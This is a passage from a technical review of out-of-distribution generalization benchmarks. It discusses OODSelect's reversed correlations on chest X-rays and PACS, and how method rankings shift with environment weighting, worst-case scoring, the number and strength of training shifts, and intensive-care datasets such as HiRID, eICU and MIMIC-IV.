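The X-ray models were trained on four collections to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from those with none. Models that did better ID also did better on the full test set of 71,433 images, but worse on a selection of 55,000 of them. The paper reports these two correlations inconsistently, as 0.86 and −0.60 in a plot but 0.85 and −0.46 in the appendix. The conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, since a slightly smaller selection of 50,000 images has a correlation of −0.83 and a Spearman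 correlation of −0.87.

The case is much weaker for PACS and for hospital 5. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue from the X-ray results that outliers don't cause the reversals, but in these two datasets the Spearman correlation is positive. By rank, better ID models still tended to do better on the selected examples, so a few extreme models probably produced the negative Pearson correlation. The PACS Pearson correlation of −0.30 also has a standard error of 0.17. The preprint's abstract describes the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of aggregation, but the NeurIPS version uses "can be", which fits these results better.

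Three studies of Camelyon17 found different relations between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose within single networks, and the 944 models in the OODSelect study have correlations of 0.99 at one hospital and 0.80 at the other. The studies used the same dataset but trained different sets of models. The correlation therefore depends on the set of models as well as the dataset, so a benchmark should include a list of the models used to compute it.

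### How much a reversed subset matters

A negative correlation shows how consistently OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, but not how much it falls. If three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% and score 70.2%, 70.1% and 70.0% on a selection, the correlation is −1, but choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy loses only 0.2 points on that selection. For the X-rays, accuracy on the full set still rises with ID accuracy. On an ordinary accuracy scale, accuracy on the 16,433 images left out must therefore rise with ID accuracy at least 3.3 times as steeply as accuracy on the selected 55,000 falls. A hospital whose patients resembled the full set would still do best with the model that has the highest ID accuracy.

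The selection may not resemble the patients of any real hospital. The optimizer chose images by whether models classified them correctly, which nobody knows when deploying a model. Researchers can use the selection as a warning only if they can describe it by something observable. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues partly do this for the X-rays, finding that models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining and on those with an enlarged central chest area. This finding would be stronger if researchers fixed these groups in advance and repeated the test on X-rays from another hospital.

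The same pattern can appear without any spurious correlation. Suppose 70% of the training patients are ill, and some models gain ID accuracy by predicting illness more readily. Those models will do worse on healthy patients, so selecting mostly healthy patients would reverse the slope of the line. The X-ray selection probably doesn't have this imbalance, because 39% of its images show no finding, compared with 38% of the full set. But this comparison rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, since the optimizer could have picked healthy and ill patients who are borderline in different ways.

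The reversals are also specific to models trained on the ID data. Pretrained image-and-text models without that training kept a positive correlation on the selected examples, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show these models to be robust, because either both sets of images were new to them or both may have been in their pretraining data. In either case, a selection made with one generation of models isn't a permanent test of whether models avoid spurious correlations. For chest X-rays, the reversal did persist when the selection was found with one family of networks and tested with another, though its strength changed.

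A benchmark that is unfit for detecting spurious correlations may still serve its intended purpose. If a company wants to know how an income model trained on nine US regions will do in New England, a test in New England gives the right estimate whether or not any spurious correlation reverses there. If a correlation holds wherever the model is used, removing it would lower accuracy. The objection from Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues applies when someone uses the New England result to claim that the model has learned only stable relationships or will cope with a change unlike any in the data.

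Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues add that a correlation that helps on average can harm some groups everywhere, and testing on more regions with the same pattern won't reveal this harm. It is easier to investigate in tables than in images. OODSelect needs only a record of which model got which row right, and WhyShift's 4,400 models per pair of environments would provide one. The rows it selects include columns such as age, occupation and place of birth, so a builder can see whether they form a recognizable group and then test that group on new data.

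## Testing whether a ranking survives other environments

OODSelect has to search for examples that reverse a relation. The ranking of two training methods can reverse without any search, if a builder holds out other environments, divides them differently or summarizes the scores in another way. Suppose a benchmark tests methods A and B in four hospitals absent from training:

| Hospital | A (%) | B (%) | A − B (points) |
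|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| 2 | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 | 6 |
| 4 | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| Average | 81 | 79.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst | 60 | 75 | −15 |

A wins on average, and B wins in the worst hospital. A builder can check how far either result depends on these four hospitals as follows:

1. Record every method's score in every test environment.
2. Leave out each test environment in turn and recalculate the ranking.
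3. Merge and divide the environments in other reasonable ways, for example by region instead of hospital.
4. Calculate the standard error of the difference between methods, treating each environment as one observation.
5. Compare the ranking by average score with the ranking in the worst environment.
6. Retrain the methods with fewer, more and different training environments.
7. Test the methods under weaker and stronger versions of the same shift.

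Steps 1 to 5 need only arithmetic on the benchmark's existing scores. Step 6 needs new training runs, and step 7 needs new test data.

### Leaving out, dividing and merging environments

Without hospital 4, A leads by 7 points. Without either hospital 1 or hospital 2, B leads by less than a point, and without hospital 3 they tie. A's lead therefore depends on including all three hospitals where it does well.

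Now suppose hospital 4 has two sites, and the builder counts them as separate environments with the same scores. B then wins on average, 78.6% to 76.8%, although no model or prediction has changed. A plain average gives every environment the same weight, so dividing a hospital in two doubles its influence. If hospital 4 has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, A's lead is

7(1 − w) − 15w = 7 − 22w

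A wins when w, the weight on hospital 4, is below 7/22, or about 32%. That weight is 25% before the division and 40% after it, so A wins only before the division. Someone who can estimate the share of future patients who will resemble those in hospital 4 can compare it with the threshold, however the builder divided the data.

Merging environments can hide a failure. If hospital 3 has three times as many patients as hospital 4 and the benchmark's builder combines them into one region, A scores 79.5% there and B scores 78.75%. A now scores higher than B in the worst environment as well as on average.

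### Uncertainty across environments

The difference between A and B has a mean of 1.5 points across the four hospitals and a standard deviation of 11.0. The standard error of the mean is therefore 11.0/√4, or about 5.5 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to 19, so we can't tell from these four hospitals which method would be better in a fifth.

The standard error from sampling patients measures uncertainty about these four hospitals only. With 10,000 patients in each, it is about 0.3 points or less, which makes A's lead of 1.5 points look conclusive. Adding patients at the same hospitals would reduce it further but leave the standard error across hospitals almost unchanged at 5.5 points. Reducing that error to 0.75 points, half of A's lead, would take about 216 hospitals with the same spread.

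The calculation assumes that the test hospitals resemble a random sample of those where the model will be used. Choosing hospital 4 because models fail there breaks this assumption, and counting its two sites separately doesn't add an independent observation. When a benchmark holds out each environment in turn, the training sets also overlap, so the scores are not fully independent. The standard error is still a much better guide than one based on rows.

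### Average or worst environment

The average score is the right one for someone who will use a model in many environments like those tested. The score in the worst environment matters more when success elsewhere can't make up for failure in one place, as for a hospital that has to rely on the model for its own patients.

The worst score is more sensitive to chance than the average score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten hospitals. With 1,000 test patients per hospital, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 78% on average, but with 100 patients it will be about 74%. Dividing the same data into more, smaller environments therefore lowers the worst score even if the model works equally well everywhere.

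The environment with the worst score may also just be the hardest to predict. Suppose the example had a fifth hospital where outcomes were almost unpredictable, and A scored 56% there and B 55%. A would then have the better worst score, and its 15-point deficit in hospital 4 would no longer affect the comparison. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in real data in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Errors varied far more between hospital databases than between training methods, so the database with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift.

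One remedy is to compare each score with the best score any method reached in the same environment. A's largest shortfall is then 15 points, in hospital 4, and B's is 8 points, in hospital 1. Hospital 5 no longer determines the result, because the methods differ by only a point there. As with the shift gap, a local model's accuracy would be a better reference than the best score.

### Adding the gap to the worst score

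The worst of a few tested environments is probably milder than the worst a model will ever meet. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, therefore propose adding an allowance that depends on how much the errors vary. With N test environments, where E_max and E_min are the highest and lowest error rates, the score is

E_max + (E_max − E_min)/(N − 2)

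Lower is better. A scores 40 + 30/2 = 55 and B scores 25 + 7/2 = 28.5, so B wins easily.

Hwang and colleagues prove that this score is an upper limit on a model's error in any environment, provided the highest and lowest observed errors differ from the true extremes by no more than 1/N of the full range of errors. A small sample often fails this condition. If errors are spread evenly over their range, the highest of four comes that close to the true maximum only about 68% of the time. The score also depends on how the builder counts environments. Dividing hospital 4 into two sites lowers A's score from 55 to 50, although this adds no new evidence.

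To test the proposal against a known worst case, Hwang and colleagues extended Colored MNIST to 101 environments that cover every strength and direction of the link between colour and label. They ran 14 training methods on only 4 to 24 of these environments, most with the link in one direction and a few with it reversed. They then measured each method's error in the worst of all 101.

In all 12 set-ups, ranking the methods by the combined score came closer to the true worst-case ranking than ranking them by the average did. The best method came first on the combined score in 25 of 36 runs, compared with 9 on the average. Adding one environment could change which method had the best average. With four environments in the common direction and one reversed, RSC had the best average. With a fifth in the common direction, MMD did, and the Spearman correlation between the average-based ranking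 and the true ranking fell from 0.30 to −0.46. Group DRO was the best method in both cases.

The advantage was much smaller on more realistic images. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the images in PACS and VLCS, which gave 64 environments for each dataset. In the 12 runs that drew on all four original environments, the combined score had an average correlation of 0.71 with the true worst case, compared with 0.64 for the average score. The gap term doesn't always help. On Colored MNIST, the worst error alone had a slightly higher correlation (0.75) than the combined score (0.72).

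These experiments define the best method as the one with the lowest worst-case error, which favours a score based on the worst error. They are good evidence that an average can be a poor guide to the worst case, but not that every user should choose a method by its worst case. A benchmark that publishes the average, the worst score and the gap lets readers choose the method that suits their own use.

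### Which environments are in the training data

A ranking can also depend on the environments that the models learn from, and the kind of variation between those environments can matter more than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* shows this by adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. In the added environment, colour matches the label for either 70% of images (the common direction) or 20% (the opposite direction). The experiment held out each environment in turn and chose settings on test data.

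The table gives accuracy in the worst environment. ARM learns to adapt to each batch of inputs. TCRI, the paper's own method, is designed to separate stable features from those specific to an environment.

| Method | Three original environments (%) | With the 70% environment (%) | With the 20% environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.5 | 16.3 | 52.6 |
| IRM | 51.0 | 43.8 | 51.6 |
| V-REx | 49.7 | 19.5 | 59.4 |
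| Group DRO | 26.0 | 36.4 | 69.7 |
| ARM | 24.2 | 14.0 | 64.7 |
| TCRI (one version) | 56.4 | 49.9 | 62.2 |

ERM's worst accuracy was 57 points below its median with the 70% environment and 9 points below with the 20% environment. For group DRO, the differences were 34 and 2 points.

The ranking changed as well. IRM was 24.5 points ahead of ERM with the original environments but one point behind with the 20% environment. TCRI fell from first place to third, behind group DRO and ARM. Reporting only one of these columns could therefore change which method appears robust.

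### How many training environments

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, trained a pretrained network on one, two or three environments from each of three image datasets. They also created a six-environment version with MixStyle, which blends the feature statistics of images from different environments. They measured the error in the held-out environment minus the average training error.

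More training environments generally reduced this gap, with two exceptions. The gap fluctuated without a clear trend when models were tested on the photographs in PACS, and the number of training environments made less difference when they were tested on the clip art in Office-Home. Wang and colleagues suggest that the photographs may resemble one of the training environments, and that the clip art may be unlike all of them. Pretraining may also explain the PACS result, since Yu and colleagues found that pretrained features alone were enough for those photographs.

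The result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Unless a researcher fixes the total number of images, adding environments also adds training data. The gap can also shrink because training error rises, which often happens when a model has to fit more varied data. The six-environment version contains no new source of images, so it tests the effect of blending more than the effect of collecting data from three more places.

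Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, kept the total training budget fixed while increasing the number of training environments. They used digits that vary in rotation and colour, and kept the test environment the same. The accuracy of CORAL, which aligns features across environments, first rose and then fell. With a weak alignment penalty, it peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4% with the most environments. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

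Their explanation is that each new environment adds constraints. Aligning every pair of environments means matching 3 pairs when there are three environments and 45 when there are ten. The model then has to drop an input that helps in most environments but behaves differently in a few, even if it would have helped in the test environment. Accuracy fell more under the stronger penalty, which supports this. Their own method, MESSI, aligns only selected groups of environments, and its accuracy fell by 1.9 points from a peak of 75.3%. But the comparison has no ERM result, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen without any alignment.

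The two studies are compatible because more environments can help when they add useful data but hurt when a method must treat them all alike. A benchmark builder can separate these effects by running ERM alongside the other methods at each number of environments, once with the total number of rows fixed and once with the number of rows per environment fixed.

### How strong the shift is

In the two-method example, suppose the four hospitals are ordered from least to most different from the training hospitals. If the benchmark included only the first three, A would be better in every environment. The ranking reverses somewhere between hospitals 3 and 4, and finding that point would require intermediate cases. Natural environments rarely form such a series, but generated shifts can.

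In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of random noise to images of handwritten digits. They trained models on clean images and the lowest noise level, using ERM and more than 20 domain generalization methods. The experiments used a small network with about 0.4 million parameters and a large one, ResNet-50, with about 25 million. For each method, they took the three models out of 20 that did best at noise level 4 and tested them at slightly higher levels.

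| Method | Small network, levels 4 / 5 / 6 (%) | Large network, levels 4 / 5 / 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 / 47.7 / 26.5 | 97.4 / 84.0 / 54.8 |
| V-REx | 90.1 / 74.3 / 53.4 | 64.6 / 32.1 / 17.4 |
| Mixup | 93.2 / 84.1 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 49.2 / 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 / 78.7 / 58.6 | 78.8 / 50.6 / 30.5 |
| SD | 81.7 / 57.7 / 35.7 | 97.8 / 92.4 / 76.5 |

In the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but 5 points behind at level 5 and 11 behind at level 6. In the large network, ERM and SD were practically tied at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6, although the size of that gap is uncertain because ERM's three models varied so much at that level (±14.6 points). The type of network mattered even more, with V-REx 12 points ahead of ERM at level 4 in the small network and 33 points behind in the large one.

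Li and colleagues chose models for their accuracy at level 4, so those scores include some luck that wouldn't carry over to level 5, which accounts for part of each drop. That luck can hardly explain losses of 30 points, or the differences between methods whose models were selected the same way. The images suggest a reason for the sudden failures. ERM relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until noise covers them, while CAD relied more on overall shape.

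Li and colleagues found that training on strong noise sometimes made models robust to all weaker shifts of the same kind, but in other tasks it helped little or even lowered accuracy under weaker shifts. A benchmark therefore needs to test models on shifts both weaker and stronger than those used in training.

### Changing the held-out hospital in intensive care

Intensive care data show the same sensitivity without any artificial shift. Rockenschaub and colleagues held out each of four data sources in turn and trained on the other three. The sources are AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland, and eICU and MIMIC-IV from the United States. The table gives AUROC in percent for predicting acute kidney injury within six hours.

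| Method | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.6 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 68.3 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 68.6 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| CORAL | 85.1 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 71.3 |
| V-REx | 80.2 | 75.4 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

V-REx is 7.1 points better than ERM when HiRID is held out and 14.8 points worse when eICU is held out, so a benchmark that held out only one of these sources could rank either method first. CORAL has the best worst-case score and group DRO the best average, but group DRO's average lead over ERM is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3 across sources.

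Group DRO was the only specialized method that was never significantly worse than ERM across three outcomes and four held-out sources. It was significantly better in two of the 12 comparisons, but Rockenschaub and colleagues used a significance threshold of 10%, at which about one comparison in 12 would show a significant difference by chance. Group DRO's average advantage over all 12 was 0.1 points, so for these data, ordinary training on pooled hospitals does about as well as the best specialized method.

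Pooling did help compared with training on a single source. Moving a model from one source to another could lower its AUROC by as much as 21 points, the drop for kidney injury from AUMCdb to eICU. The pooled models often matched the best single-source model, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a new hospital can't know in advance which single source would suit it best.

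Pooling didn't remove the need for local data, however. For sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the pooled model reached an AUROC of 78.7%, 1.8 points higher than the model trained only on eICU but 3.7 points lower than the local one. Pooled models also frequently overestimated patients' risks, an error that AUROC doesn't detect.

### Nine intensive care databases

Londschien and colleagues used a larger and more varied collection, with 400,000 patients from nine databases. They trained on up to six databases of mostly adult patients. They used the other three, which they expected to be very different, only for testing: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

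Their method, anchor regression, discourages a model from predicting systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. If r_i is the prediction error for row i, and environment e has n_e rows with an average error of r̄_e, it minimizes

Σ_i r_i² + (γ − 1) Σ_e n_e r̄_e²

With γ = 1, this is ordinary pooled least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on removing each hospital's average error. Londschien and colleagues also built a version with boosted trees.

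For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the tree version lowered the squared error by about 1% in four held-out databases and 3% in the children's hospital, with no comparable gain in the other four. The researchers also calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. In the older of the two Boston databases, the best value of γ lowered the error by about 1%, which roughly doubled the number of patients needed.

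The paper concludes that the method helps most in the most dissimilar databases, but this depends partly on whether the gain is measured as a percentage or in number of patients. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain but a relatively small gain in patients, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model with any γ.

The gains also depend on choosing γ well. Holding out one training database at a time usually selected a value between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this range reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three different ones. A hospital that had to choose γ without local outcomes could therefore get worse results than the best ones in their plots.

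They also checked whether the result held under other definitions of the training environments. Instead of defining environments by database, they tried a combination of database, admission type, insurance, ward and year, then diagnosis codes, and finally individual patients. When they predicted lactate, a marker of poor circulation, the linear method could improve on ordinary training in the same three held-out databases under every definition. The tree version showed a similar but noisier pattern. This is stronger evidence than a result from one division of the data, though it again relies on using the best γ for each database.

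The two intensive care studies don't contradict each other. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested different methods, on four of the six databases that Londschien and colleagues treated as similar. Pooling may be harder to improve on when the new hospital resembles the old ones.

Even a model trained on data from many hospitals can fail at a new one if the outcome depends on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. These models had performed very well on independent data from many institutions but did much worse at one outside hospital. New models trained there with the same method and inputs worked well. According to the study, the likely explanation is that the decision to move a child to intensive care depends on local factors such as free beds, staffing and treatment protocols.

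Whether a hospital should use outside data depends on how much local data it has. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three cases. With very few local patients, an imported model trained on outside data works best unchanged. With more, it works best after the hospital adjusts it to local data. With enough, a model trained only on local data is at least as good. A benchmark can estimate where these changes occur by training models on increasing numbers of patients from each held-out hospital and plotting their scores next to the imported model's.
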